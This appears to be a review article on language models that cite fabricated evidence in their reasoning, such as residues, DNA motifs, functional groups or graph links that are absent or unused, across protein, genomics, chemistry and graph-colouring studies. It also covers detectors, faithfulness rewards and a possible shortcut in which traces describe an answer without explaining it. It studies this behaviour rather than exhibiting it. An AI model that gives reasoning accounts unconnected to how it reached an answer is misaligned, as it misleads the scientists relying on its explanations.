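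Lu and colleagues don't split the 38, so anywhere from 18 to 56 answers could cite wrong residues. Whatever the split, the model's evidence and conclusion didn't match for a third of the proteins. In one case, the model correctly named Asp174, an aspartate, as the active site, but then called the protein a serine protease, a class of enzyme that relies on a serine. The reference lists it as an aspartic protease, as the model's own evidence suggested.

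An answer presented as right can still differ from the reference in some details. One such answer in Lu and colleagues' paper lists His431, His435 and His441 as holding a zinc atom. The reference lists His431, His435 and Cys623 instead, and puts His441 in the active site. The model's version may be better, because the spacing of the three histidines matches a well-known family of enzymes in which all three hold the zinc. A strict comparison with the database would still count the claim about His441 as false.

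### Residues the model cites but doesn't read

RumiFold's design allows a direct test of where its claims come from. When the model folds a protein, it stores a row of numbers for each residue at each layer, and these rows are its only source of information about the protein when it writes. If "binds zinc at Cys14" came from the rows for residue 14, erasing them should change the statement. Lu and colleagues replaced the cited rows with averages from the training data, and the model still made the same statement 93% of the time.

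The statement could still be true despite this result. Folding mixes information between residues, so other rows may also carry signs of a zinc site at position 14. The model may also have identified the protein's family and used learned information about where such proteins usually bind zinc. The edit was also incomplete, because Lu and colleagues didn't change the part of each row that determines how much attention the row gets. But the claim's wording suggests an observation of one residue, and the model mostly didn't need that residue's stored contents to make the claim.

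The claims didn't help the model predict function, either. Lu and colleagues had the model write down a protein's functional residues and then predict the protein's function with that text in the prompt. On a test set of 3,726 proteins, this lowered its score from 0.682 to 0.624, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.623 when they replaced the positions with random ones and 0.625 when they used another protein's residues, so the content of the text made almost no difference.

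The model's answers about function do depend on the real catalytic residues, the ones that carry out an enzyme's reaction. Lu and colleagues took 1,448 enzymes that the model had correctly called catalytic and replaced those residues and their neighbours with alanine, a simple amino acid. The model no longer gave that answer for 32% of them, compared with 3% when the changes were at random positions. Restoring the original stored rows at only the catalytic residues recovered 90% of the lost answers. So the model can use a protein's active site to answer a question while writing down residues that come from somewhere else, and a reader can't detect this from the text alone.

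### Expert scores for traces

Another approach is to have experts rate whole traces. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SciReasoner, a model that cites pieces of an encoded structure in its reasoning. For a protein, it might quote VVVV, a string in an alphabet that describes local shape, as evidence of a helix. Experts compared its traces with those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model, without knowing which was which. On a scale from 1 to 10, SciReasoner averaged 8.8 for both avoiding hallucination and grounding in evidence, while DeepSeek averaged 4.6 and 4.5.

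These numbers come from 177 judgments that pool proteins with crystals and chemical reactions, so they aren't specific to proteins. They also don't measure how many claims were false. The models differed by 4.1 to 4.8 points on all five scales, including coherence and plausibility, which suggests that experts who preferred a trace may have rated it higher on every scale.

Tang and colleagues also used GPT-5.5 to judge traces about the biological processes that proteins take part in. It scored SciReasoner and DeepSeek almost equally for fidelity to the input (8.27 and 8.04), but scored SciReasoner higher for biological plausibility (8.68 and 6.63). The large advantage that experts saw in grounding doesn't appear in GPT-5.5's fidelity scores, though the two results don't strictly conflict because the experts judged a different set of traces. Neither kind of score establishes whether the quotations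 are real, but searching the encoded structure for each quoted string would.

### Computing the motifs first

If models can't reliably find motifs, software can find them first and put them in the prompt. *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (Duan, Ba and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2 on pairs of enhancers. In one task, the model had to match two sequences to the two types of human cell in which they were active. In the other, it had to decide which of two sequences was more active in a single cell type. Guessing would score 50% on both.

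| Model and input | Matching to cell type (%) | More active of two (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, raw DNA only | 49 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2, with motifs and share of G and C | not run | 74 |
| Enformer, a specialised DNA model | 68 | 94 |

Some of the large rise in accuracy from 38% to 74% may have come from the model no longer using a bad rule of thumb. Random guessing on 100 pairs would score 38% or less only about 1% of the time, so the model may have been picking up a real cue in the raw DNA and reading it backwards. In that case, reversing its answers would have given 62%. The comparison also doesn't count invented motifs, so it can't show that supplying the real ones stopped the model from making up others.

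Duan and colleagues then trained their own model, R3LM, which writes an explanation from the supplied motifs before predicting how active the sequence is. To check whether the explanations were grounded, they measured "motif coverage", the share of supplied motifs that the explanation mentions. Coverage was high, but it can't detect invented motifs. If the prompt lists ten motifs and the explanation cites all ten plus five invented ones, coverage is still 100%. Detecting the invented motifs requires measuring the share of cited motifs that were in the prompt, which in this example is 67%.

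In R3LM, the explanations affect the predictions. When Duan and colleagues swapped explanations between sequences, the correlation between predicted and measured activity in one cell type fell from 0.82 to 0.02. An invented motif could therefore make R3LM's predictions worse, unlike in RumiFold, where random residues did no more harm than the model's own residues.

Motifs supplied in the prompt can also be present in the sequence but uninformative. Duan and colleagues scanned each 200-letter sequence with weight matrices and kept matches that random DNA would produce less than once in 20,000 positions. Each matrix is tested at nearly 400 positions across both strands and would produce about 0.02 matches by chance, so a library of 500 matrices would produce about ten. They kept 10 to 15 matches per sequence. Many of these could be chance matches, and an explanation that cited them would still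 pass any check against the prompt.

### Rules for interpreting a number

A model can also misdescribe a correct number. In *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS*, Dutta, Obusan and colleagues (2026) describe an early prototype in which a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, interpreted predictions of how a one-letter change in DNA affects protein binding. It reported that the change produced a "gain in binding" for Sp1, citing a log-odds ratio of 3.02, which is roughly an eightfold difference in odds. But the predicted probability of binding fell from 0.007 to 0.0009 with the change. Both values are far below the 0.5 that the researchers required for binding, so Sp1 was not predicted to bind in either case.

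In the finished system, ARGUS, fixed code interprets the predictions. If both probabilities are below 0.5, the code labels the result "no confident binding", and the language model can't change the label. Other code compares each prediction with experimental data where available, and gives no verdict when the evidence is missing or mixed. The language model writes the final report and, optionally, chooses which database to consult next.

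Dutta and colleagues ran the system on five predictions at two places in the genome. It reached a verdict on one and abstained on the other four. They didn't measure how often it invents or misstates evidence compared with an ordinary model. They acknowledge that the written report could still contain errors, because a language model writes it freely.

The Sp1 case also shows how much depends on the program that supplies the numbers. At the same position in the genome, the newer system starts from a predicted Sp1 binding probability of 0.9995 for both letters, while the prototype had less than 0.01. Dutta and colleagues don't explain the difference. Applying fixed rules would have given a consistent interpretation of either pair of numbers, even though at least one pair must be badly wrong.

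### Numbers that must come from a tool

In *PEN-STACK*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) measured how often language models invent numbers. Their software helps plan how to insert genes into human DNA, and it records which tool produced each number it reports. They wrote 40 planning requests, each calling for the same six quantities, such as a safety score for the site and the expected number of unintended edits. No model can work these out without a tool, so they counted any number without a tool call behind it as fabricated. The table gives shares of the 240 quantities.

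| Model | No tools: fabricated | No tools, told not to invent: fabricated | With tools: fabricated | With tools: resolved by a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | 100% | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 97.1% | 2.1% | 0% | 27% |

The first column overstates how often models would fabricate values unprompted, because the instructions required them to fill in all six fields. It does show that models will make up numbers when a form requires them. A simple instruction not to invent values removed nearly all of the fabrication.

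Ali and colleagues argue that prompting still offers no guarantee. After finding zero fabrications in 240 quantities, they put the upper limit of the true rate at 1.58%, with 95% confidence. That calculation treats the quantities as independent, although each response contained six of them. Treating each of the 40 responses as one observation gives an upper limit of nearly 9% for the share of responses with a fabricated number. The same limit applies to the zeros reported for tools, so those 40 requests provide no stronger evidence. The better argument for the tools is their design, which gives an unsupported number no ordinary way to enter a result.

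With the tools, the small model Qwen2.5 invented nothing, but it resolved only 27% of the quantities, and that figure includes some replies that the value was unknown. The test is also narrow, because Ali and colleagues wrote the requests and the scoring rule for their own system and tested no frontier model.

A record of where a number came from also can't show that the number is accurate. One of the tools predicts how strongly an inserted gene will be expressed at a given site. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.57 with measured expression when it received the detailed data it was trained on, but only about 0.16 with the coarser data that the service uses by default. The software flags predictions from the coarser data as unvalidated, but a user who checked only that a number came from a tool would accept them too.

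## Chemical groups that are not in the molecule

Chemists explain much of what a molecule does by its functional groups, small arrangements of atoms that tend to react the same way in any molecule. A carboxylic acid group usually makes a molecule acidic, and an amine group usually makes it basic. Language models cite functional groups when they reason about molecules, as they cite motifs in DNA, but some of the groups they cite aren't in the molecule.

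A program can check exactly whether a molecule contains a functional group, so chemistry is a good field for counting invented evidence rather than just collecting examples. Li and colleagues did this for four reasoning models, each answering 16,107 prompts. In one case, a model called Chem-R had to work out a molecule from a written description. Its trace mentioned nitrogen atoms, but it gave the correct molecule, which contains no nitrogen.

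### Why a text search is not enough

Models usually read and write molecules in SMILES, a notation that lists the atoms one after another. Ethanol is CCO, two carbons and an oxygen in a row, with the hydrogens left out. An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses mark a branch, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, so benzene is c1ccccc1.

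Searching for exact letters can find a motif in DNA, but it doesn't work for SMILES. A carboxylic acid group is a carbon with one oxygen on a double bond and a second oxygen that carries a hydrogen. Somebody might look for it by searching for the text C(=O)O:

| Molecule | SMILES | Contains the text C(=O)O? | Has a carboxylic acid group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acetic acid | CC(=O)O | Yes | Yes |
| Acetic acid, starting from the other end | OC(=O)C | No | Yes |
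| Methyl acetate, an ester | CC(=O)OC | Yes | No |

The search misses the group in the second row because the same molecule has several valid spellings. In the third row, it detects a group that isn't there, since the second oxygen in an ester is attached to another carbon and has no hydrogen.

Chemistry software avoids both errors by turning the string into a graph of atoms and bonds and looking for a smaller graph inside it, which chemists call substructure matching. The documentation for RDKit, a free toolkit that most of the studies here rely on, uses the pattern C(=O)[OH] for a carboxylic acid. The [OH] requires an oxygen with a hydrogen, so the pattern matches acetic acid in either spelling but not the ester.

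The match is exact, but a carelessly written pattern produces wrong results. The same documentation includes a molecule in which an oxygen links a benzene ring to an ordinary carbon. The molecule is an ether, but the pattern COC doesn't match it because a capital C in a pattern excludes aromatic carbons. The pattern COc does match it. A checker who tested for ethers with COC alone would mark a true claim as fabricated. Similarly, C(=O)[OH] misses acetate, CC(=O)[O-], which is acetic acid that has lost the hydrogen from its OH group.

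### From a trace to a score

Li and colleagues' detector first separates the trace from the final answer. It then uses fixed rules to find names of functional groups, ring systems and classes of molecule in the trace, including synonyms. On the task with written descriptions, the rules skip groups mentioned only as part of a starting material, because saying that an ester comes from an acid doesn't imply that the ester still has an acid group. Finally, the detector looks for each claimed group by substructure matching, without an LLM judge.

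Where it looks depends on the task:

| Task | What can support a claimed group |
|---|---|
| Write a molecule from a description | The description, the model's answer or the reference answer |
| Describe a given molecule | The given molecule |
| Retrosynthesis: propose starting materials for a product | The product or the proposed starting materials |
| Design or edit a molecule to order | The original molecule, the instruction or the model's answer |

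A claim counts as fabricated only if none of these supports it. Li and colleagues call this an extrinsic reasoning fabrication, or ER.

This rule is lenient. Suppose a description fits ethanol, but the model writes that the molecule has a carboxylic acid group and answers with acetic acid. The claim is false for ethanol, but acetic acid does have the group, so the detector accepts the claim and records the mistake as an error in the answer. ER therefore misses some fabricated evidence, but only when the answer is wrong, because a right answer has the same groups as the reference.

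To score a trace, the detector first works out the share of its claims that have no support:

u = 1 − (1/*m*) × sum of *g*(*c*)

where *m* is the number of claims, and *g*(*c*) is 1 if claim *c* has support and 0 if it doesn't. The score is then

ER = min(100, κ × u)

where κ is 75 for writing a molecule from a description and 60 for every other task. Suppose a trace for the description task claims a hydroxyl group, an ester, a benzene ring and an amine, and only the amine has no support. Then u = 1 − 3/4 = 0.25, and ER = 75 × 0.25 = 18.75.

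A given ER score means different things on different tasks, and it is not a percentage of claims. The same four claims would score 15 in retrosynthesis. The score also depends heavily on the number of claims in the trace. One invented group scores 75 if it is the only claim but 7.5 if it is one of ten. Assigning a molecule to a class it doesn't belong to, such as calling it a steroid when it isn't one, adds a similar penalty.

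To test the extraction rules, one of the researchers, who has expertise in chemistry, read 257 extracted claims without knowing which model had written them or the detector's verdict. The extraction was correct for 249 (96.9%). Given the sample size, the true rate is probably between 94% and 98%.

The audit didn't measure recall, the share of all claims in the traces that the rules find. The detector doesn't score claims worded outside its vocabulary. It also doesn't assess whether a reaction would work or whether a true claim is relevant. The rates that Li and colleagues report therefore apply only to claims the detector recognises, and the number of fabrications it misses is unknown.

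Extraction is the hard part of this method, and small choices can affect the results. Cook and Masala (2026), in *Trustworthy Molecular AI*, built a similar checker for descriptions of 451 antibacterial and antimicrobial compounds, with patterns for 21 functional groups. To allow for varied terminology, they accepted names that differed from a known one by up to three letters. But "amine" and "amide" are different groups whose names differ by one letter, and "ester" and "ether" are different groups whose names differ by two. Unless such a checker tries exact names first, it could confirm a false claim or reject a true one. Cook and Masala also count groups that a description leaves out, which ER doesn't.

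Their results also show why a checker has to compare the description with the molecule. When they asked three models to describe acetic acid, Llama 3.1 got a perfect score for grammar but called the molecule formaldehyde.

### Right answers with invented groups

Chem-R wrote molecules from 3,300 descriptions, and 35% of its traces contained at least one fabricated group. It got 41% of the molecules exactly right. The table shows how fabrication and correctness overlap, with the bottom row calculated by subtraction.

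| Chem-R's answer | No fabricated group | At least one fabricated group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 28% | 13% | 41% |
| Wrong | 37% | 22% | 59% |

Fabricated groups appeared in the traces of nearly a third of the right answers and fewer than half of the wrong ones. An answer was right about 37% of the time if its trace contained a fabrication and about 43% of the time if it didn't, so a fabricated group is a very weak sign that an answer is wrong. The same comparison can't be made for the invented DNA motifs, because Long and colleagues examined only wrong answers.

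ER scores were also almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. Mean ER was 6.4 for right answers and 6.8 for wrong ones, and the correlation between ER and being exactly right was below 0.02 in size, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was −0.04 for describing molecules and −0.05 for retrosynthesis. On tasks that involve designing or editing molecules, Chem-R was slightly more accurate when its trace contained a fabrication.

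However, the scoring rule probably hides part of the relationship. A wrong answer adds a molecule that can support false claims, as with the acetic acid above, so ER is a looser test for wrong answers than for right ones. Comparing every claim with the correct molecule would presumably reveal more fabrications behind wrong answers. The number behind right answers would stay about the same, so the 13% would still hold.

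The description task was also one of Chem-R's better ones, with a mean ER of 6.7 compared with 15.1 in retrosynthesis. The gap is larger than it looks because the two tasks are scored on different scales. Dividing by κ, and ignoring the penalty for invented classes, gives roughly 9% of the claims in an average trace for descriptions and 25% for retrosynthesis.

Two other models trained for chemistry, ChemDFM-R and ether-0, also fabricated groups, as did a small general-purpose model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Averaged over twelve tasks, ER ranged from 7.6 for the best of the four models to 26.4 for the worst. Even the best model fabricated about 14% of the groups it claimed.

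### Uncertainty and length

One might expect a model to invent evidence mainly when it is unsure of the answer. Li and colleagues looked for this with semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. They sampled ten responses to each prompt, put responses with the same meaning into one group, and calculated

H = −sum over groups of *p* log *p*

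where *p* is the share of the ten responses in a group. With natural logarithms, H is 0 if all ten responses agree, 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers, and 2.30 if all ten differ.

Average semantic entropy varied only from about 1.07 to 1.37 between models, while their hallucination scores varied several-fold. The models with higher entropy, meaning the less certain ones, also tended to hallucinate less.

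This rules out uncertainty as an explanation of why some models fabricate more than others, but not of when a single model fabricates. The comparison has only five points, and each is an average over all the tasks, so it can't show whether a model fabricates more on the questions that are hard for it. Semantic entropy also mostly measures disagreement between final answers, so it could be low for a model that gives the same molecule ten times but mentions an amine in only three of the traces.

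Trace length was a somewhat better predictor. Models that wrote more generally fabricated more, and the one with the longest traces fabricated the most. But a later, retrained version of Chem-R fabricated far less even though its traces were as long as before, so long traces don't have to contain more false claims.

### Changing the trace and changing the question

False claims about functional groups often appear in traces that lead to right answers, so the claims may have little effect on the answers. To test this, Li and colleagues took responses with right answers, replaced the names of functional groups in the trace with wrong ones, and had the model write a new answer from the edited text. For comparison, they made the same kind of replacement in the question and left the trace unchanged.

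Both results were available for 669 of Chem-R's right answers:

| What the researchers changed | Answers that became wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Functional groups in the trace | 34 of 669 | 5.1% |
| A functional group in the question | 276 of 669 | 41.3% |

The pattern held for the three models tested this way, across two sets of tasks. Editing the trace turned 1% to 11% of the correct answers into wrong ones, while editing the question did so for 16% to 78%.

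In the second row, changing an acid in the description to an amine also changes the right answer, so a model that correctly follows the new description is marked wrong. The 41.3% therefore shows that Chem-R uses the names of groups when they appear in the question. Without this check that the edits are strong enough to matter, the 5.1% could mean that the model ignores the names of groups everywhere.

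In another test, Li and colleagues gave the model the edited text followed by its original correct answer, instead of having it write a new one, and recorded the probability it assigned to each token of that answer. Changing a group in the question lowered the average log-probability by 0.20, a drop of about 18% in the probability of a typical token. Changing a group in the trace lowered it by 0.0007, a drop of less than 0.1%.

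The effect was also tiny for groups that the model had worked out itself, with drops between 0.0004 and 0.0013. This suggests that the effect is not small merely because the trace often repeats groups from the question, where the model can still read the correct name after the edit.

The claims do have some effect. In a larger set of 4,950 right answers, wrong group names in the trace made 7% of the answers wrong, while harmless synonyms, used as a control, made 2.3% wrong. Li and colleagues describe these rates as close, but with so many answers the difference is too large to be chance. It suggests that about one right answer in twenty depended on the groups named in the trace.

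The edits also put false claims into traces that had been accurate, so they show only that Chem-R relies little on statements about chemical groups in general. It is reasonable to assume that it relies equally little on statements about groups it invents, but nobody tested this directly.

### Working notes in the same trace

Replacing Chem-R's whole trace with one written for a different molecule turned about 30% of its correct answers wrong. Something in the trace must therefore matter more than the group names, and the best candidate is the SMILES that Chem-R writes while reasoning. It often writes part of the molecule, such as a ring with one branch, before giving the full structure.

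Li and colleagues replaced these drafts with valid SMILES for a different structure and left the prose unchanged. They made this edit and the others only to traces that contained a draft and ended in a correct answer. The table includes the retrained version of Chem-R.

| Edit to the trace | Chem-R: answers spoiled | Retrained Chem-R: answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong names for functional groups | 5.7% | 1.8% |
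| Wrong SMILES in place of the draft | 11.4% | 31.9% |

Replacing the draft with a placeholder did less harm than replacing it with a wrong draft. The wrong draft must therefore have steered the model towards a different molecule, because if the harm came only from losing the right draft, the placeholder would have done just as much.

Sometimes the "draft" is already the finished answer, which the model then copies, but this explains only some of the errors that follow a wrong draft. 77% of Chem-R's traces with drafts contained only part of the structure, and among those, a wrong draft still made 11.5% of the answers wrong.

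Li and colleagues therefore describe the trace as a scratchpad that mixes false prose with working notes that matter. This is a problem for a chemist who reads the trace to decide whether to trust the answer, because the sentences about functional groups are the easiest part to follow but the least informative about where the answer came from. The experiments didn't include chemists, so it is unknown whether such sentences mislead them.

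The scratchpad has only a limited effect on Chem-R's answers. Nearly 89% of its right answers stayed right when the draft was wrong, and the question had far more influence than any part of the trace. Traces also differ between models. ChemDFM-R wrote SMILES in only 8% of the traces behind its right answers. By one measure, its answers were instead most sensitive to the words for scaffolds (the core ring structures of molecules) and the numbered positions on them. Li and colleagues didn't confirm this by editing those words, so the evidence for ChemDFM-R is weaker than for Chem-R.

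### Why rewarding answers does not remove fabrication

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Chem-R*, trained a model to reason in two stages, neither of which checked the claims in its reasoning. They first had a stronger model write example traces for Chem-R to imitate. They gave this teacher the correct functional groups and the final answer, so it had less need to guess. To filter the examples, they deleted the answer from each trace and had the teacher produce it again from the reasoning alone. They kept the trace if the new answer was correct, so a false claim that didn't change the answer would pass.

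The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The score depended only on the answer. Suppose Chem-R writes four responses and three give the right molecule, one of them after citing an amine that doesn't exist. All three earn the same reward, so training makes them all more likely, including the one with the invented amine.

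Li and colleagues put this argument in general terms. Let *T* be the trace, *A* the model's answer and *y* the correct one. Training on answers alone maximises

J = average of *r*(*A*, *y*)

and *T* doesn't appear in it. If two models give the same answers equally often, they get the same J, even if one never invents evidence and the other does so in every trace. Nothing in the reward favours the honest one.

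A reward for right answers would indirectly discourage false claims if those claims led to wrong answers. In Chem-R, this effect must be weak, because fabrications are almost as common in traces that reach right answers as in those that reach wrong ones, and changing the chemical groups named in a trace rarely changes the answer.

The history of the model fits the argument. Li and colleagues ran the same prompts through four versions of it and measured the share of claimed groups that were fabricated:

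| Version | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before any training in chemistry | 34.7% |
| After learning from example traces | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers alone (the released Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After further training with a reward that also checks claims | 4.3% |

The original chat model had the highest rate of naming groups that weren't in the molecule, so training in chemistry didn't cause the problem. Learning from a teacher that had the correct groups reduced the rate, and rewarding right answers afterwards didn't change it.

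### Paying only for clean traces

For the last version, which they call Chem-R-Faithful, Li and colleagues used their detector during training. The reward for each response was

0.1 × format + 0.4 × answer (only if ER = 0) + 0.4 × (1 − hallucination/100) + 0.2 × grounded

The hallucination score combines ER, with a weight of 0.25, and three other kinds of error. The grounded term, which can reach 2, rises with the number of real groups named in the trace, up to five, and falls if some of the named groups are invented. Most importantly, the second term gives no reward for a correct answer if the trace contains even one fabricated claim.

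Suppose a response gives the right answer to a description, and the only error in its trace is an invented amine named alongside three real groups. ER is 18.75, the answer term is lost, and the total reward is about 0.66. Without the amine, the reward would be 1.14. Naming no groups would presumably earn 0.90, so the model can't get the highest reward by naming none.

This worked well by the detector's own measure. Mean ER fell from 6.7 to 1.8 on descriptions and from 15.1 to 0.8 in retrosynthesis, and between 84% and 91% of traces in each set of tasks now had no fabricated chemical groups. The answers didn't get worse. The extra training took 106 hours of processor time, which is short by the standards of the field.

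Some of the improvement may not be real, because the same detector set the reward and measured the result. The model could have learned to make fewer false claims, or to phrase some of them in ways the detector misses. To tell these apart, a person would have to read the new traces in full, including the claims that the rules don't extract. Some of the remaining 4.3% may also not be fabrication. The audit found that about 3% of extractions were mistaken, and if most of those were counted as "fabricated", they could account for much of the 4.3%.

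Li and colleagues report that the share of responses in which the trace already contained the complete final answer rose from 14% to 22%, and they warn that this may be a shortcut. A claim counts as supported if the group is in the model's answer, so a model that settles on a molecule early can read the groups off it and describe them correctly, whether or not the molecule is right. The claims would then be true of the answer without being reasons for it, and the trace would contain fewer unsupported claims but be no more informative about how the model chose the molecule.

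Drafts influence the retrained model more, which is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A wrong draft made 34.6% of the right answers wrong even when the trace contained only part of the structure, so copying a finished answer can't be the whole explanation. Li and colleagues trained the model once, from one starting point, and present the result as a proof of concept.

### Larger models

The models in these experiments are small, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, and two of them, ether-0 and ChemDFM-R, are poor at reading molecules. *MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 open models on 5,111 questions that software can answer exactly, such as how many rings a molecule has or which atoms belong to a given group. ether-0 scored 6.5% and ChemDFM-R scored 8.7%, while the best general-purpose model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 47.5%. Chemistry training usually made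 a model worse at these questions than the general model it started from.

Bartmann and colleagues also rated 300 traces for questions that no model had answered correctly. In these traces, the models mostly got the basic notation and the rings right but failed on tasks that included recognising functional groups. A model that can't identify the groups in a string has little basis for what it writes about them, so the rates for Chem-R and its peers may not apply to models that read molecules better.

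Bigger models still make many errors in their reasoning steps. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a template to fill in for each question. Each step had a field for something code could check, such as a pattern, a count or a structure. A trace passed only if every check succeeded. The table covers two of their eighteen tasks, and its last two columns are both about deciding whether two SMILES strings describe the same molecule.

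| Model | Counting functional groups: traces that pass | Same molecule or not: right answers | Same molecule or not: traces that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.7% | 94.3% | 61.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% | 96.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35.7% | 90.7% | 23.3% |

On at least two-thirds of the questions about matching strings, GPT-5.2 gave the right answer but failed at least one check in its reasoning trace. Guessing explains some of this, since faulty reasoning can easily lead to the right answer on a yes-or-no question.

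These failures include more than fabricated groups. A single error in any field fails a trace, whether it is an invented amine, a miscounted ring or a badly written pattern. Guo and colleagues don't report how many of the failures were claims about something absent from the molecule. Their results show that right answers with faulty steps are common in much stronger models than Chem-R, but these results can't be compared with Chem-R's 35%. Newer models have since replaced all three in the table.

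### True claims and wrong answers

Removing false claims doesn't make the answers right. In *MolLean*, Li and Bian (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B reason in a formal language, with a program that tracks the molecule and tests each declared step. For example, the model might add a ring and then write that the molecule has 25 carbon atoms. If the molecule actually has 27, the program rejects the statement and returns the reason, and the model can revise its trace up to eight times.

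On the same 3,300 descriptions that Chem-R worked from, this raised the share of right answers from 18.1% with ordinary reasoning to 33.1%. By the end, 79.0% of the traces passed every check, but 1,533 answers, or 46% of the total, were wrong even though the program had accepted every step.

Correctness and sound reasoning were more closely linked here than in Chem-R. Only 17 of the 692 traces that failed a check (2.5%) led to the right molecule, compared with 41% of those that passed. This is probably because the program takes the answer from the molecule built by the steps, so a faulty step usually makes the answer wrong. A model reasoning in ordinary prose can describe an amine and then give a molecule without one.

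The checks cover only what the model declares, and revising a trace to satisfy them can make it worse. In one case, the model's first attempt at a salt was correct, but the program rejected it because the two parts of a salt aren't bonded to each other. The model then removed both the chloride and its statement that the molecule should contain chloride. The program accepted the new trace, even though its answer was wrong.

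## Links that are not in the graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, called vertices, and a list of links between pairs of them. Colouring a graph means giving every vertex a colour so that no two linked vertices have the same one, and the puzzle is whether a given number of colours is enough. Universities solve the same puzzle when they schedule exams. Each exam is a vertex, each time slot is a colour, and a link joins any two exams that share a student.

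Fabricated evidence is unusually easy to detect in graph colouring because the prompt lists every link. If a model writes that vertices 5 and 7 are linked, a program only has to look for (5,7) or (7,5) in the list. Checking for many DNA motifs requires choosing a cut-off, and checking for chemical groups requires writing a pattern, but this check needs neither. A program can also check the answer by trying every colouring, since eight vertices and four colours allow only 4^8, or 65,536.

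The type of wrong answer also suggests which mistake the model made. An extra link can rule out valid colourings but can't make an invalid one valid, so a model that invents a link may call a graph impossible to colour when it isn't. A model that forgets a link is more likely to give a colouring that breaks the rules.

### One pair that must share a colour

*Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) includes one of the puzzles given to models. It has eight vertices, numbered 0 to 7, and four colours. The prompt lists links between 21 of the 28 pairs of vertices. Only the seven unlinked pairs can share a colour: 0–1, 0–2, 0–4, 1–6, 2–4, 3–6 and 5–7.

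Vertices 1, 2, 3 and 5 are all linked to one another, so they need four different colours. The same is true of 1, 2, 3 and 7. Vertices 5 and 7 must therefore both take the one colour that 1, 2 and 3 leave over, which is allowed because 5 and 7 aren't linked. This colouring works:

| Colour | Vertices |
|---|---|
| Green | 0, 2, 4 |
| Red | 1, 6 |
| Blue | 3 |
| Yellow | 5, 7 |

Suppose a model writes that vertices 5 and 7 are linked. Vertices 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7 would then all be linked to one another and need five colours, so the model would conclude that four colours aren't enough. Its logic would be sound, but its answer would be wrong because of one false claim about the input.

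Seven links are missing from the graph. Adding either 5–7 or 2–4 alone makes it impossible to colour, but a model could invent any one of the other five and still find a valid colouring.

### How many wrong answers the invented links explain

Heyman and Zylberberg tested six reasoning models: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 Mini. All six date from 2024 or 2025 and their developers have since replaced them, so the error rates don't describe current models. The puzzles came from Heyman and Zylberberg's earlier study, *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025). The puzzles used 500 random graphs, each with eight vertices and 14 to 23 links. Of these graphs, 306 can be coloured with four colours.

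Each puzzle came in two wordings. The "Math" wording describes a graph with numbered vertices. The "Friends" wording describes eight people, from Alice to Heather, who are going to a party and don't want to wear the same colour shirt as any of their friends. The researchers gave each model each puzzle five times in each wording, for a total of 5,000 answers per model, or per effort setting for models with several.

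Accuracy varied a lot between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the colourable graphs wrong in the Math wording and more than 20% in the Friends wording, while o3-mini at its highest effort setting made two errors in 5,000 answers. For almost every model, the most common error was calling a colourable graph impossible to colour, the error that links the model had invented would cause.

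To find invented links, Heyman and Zylberberg wrote programs that scanned the models' text for claims that two vertices were linked. They then read the apparent false claims and discarded those that the programs had misread. This removed false alarms but didn't recover claims that the programs had missed, so the counts are roughly lower bounds. The researchers didn't look for forgotten links, because omissions from a trace are harder to notice.

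How much text the researchers could search depended on the model. They could see the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 Mini. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini at high effort, they had only the explanation that came with the answer, and they searched it only when the model had wrongly answered "impossible". The explanations from o1-mini and from o3-mini at lower effort weren't reliably detailed enough to search.

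An invented link in a wrong answer may not have caused the error. Heyman and Zylberberg therefore checked whether the graph would be impossible to colour if the invented links existed. If so, the answer was right for the graph the model had described. The table includes the highest and lowest shares they cite. Its second column is out of 1,530 attempts, since each wording had 306 colourable graphs and five attempts at each.

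| Model and wording | Wrongly answered "impossible" | Invented links would make the answer right | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Friends | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Math | 39 | 33 | 85% |
| Grok 3 Mini (low effort), Math | 143 | 17 | 12% |

Errors of this kind occurred in 1.0% of all 1,530 attempts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.2% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1% for Grok 3 Mini. Grok 3 Mini's share is very different from the other two mainly because of its other mistakes. It also called many graphs impossible for reasons that the search didn't identify.

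Coincidence could explain some of the matches, but it is unlikely to account for shares of 85% or 94%. In the printed example, a false link chosen at random would make the graph impossible to colour two times out of seven (29%). That chance differs between graphs, and it is zero in many of those with fewer links. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro is also less reliable than it looks, because the model sometimes gave exactly the same response to repeated prompts, so its 16 errors may include duplicates.

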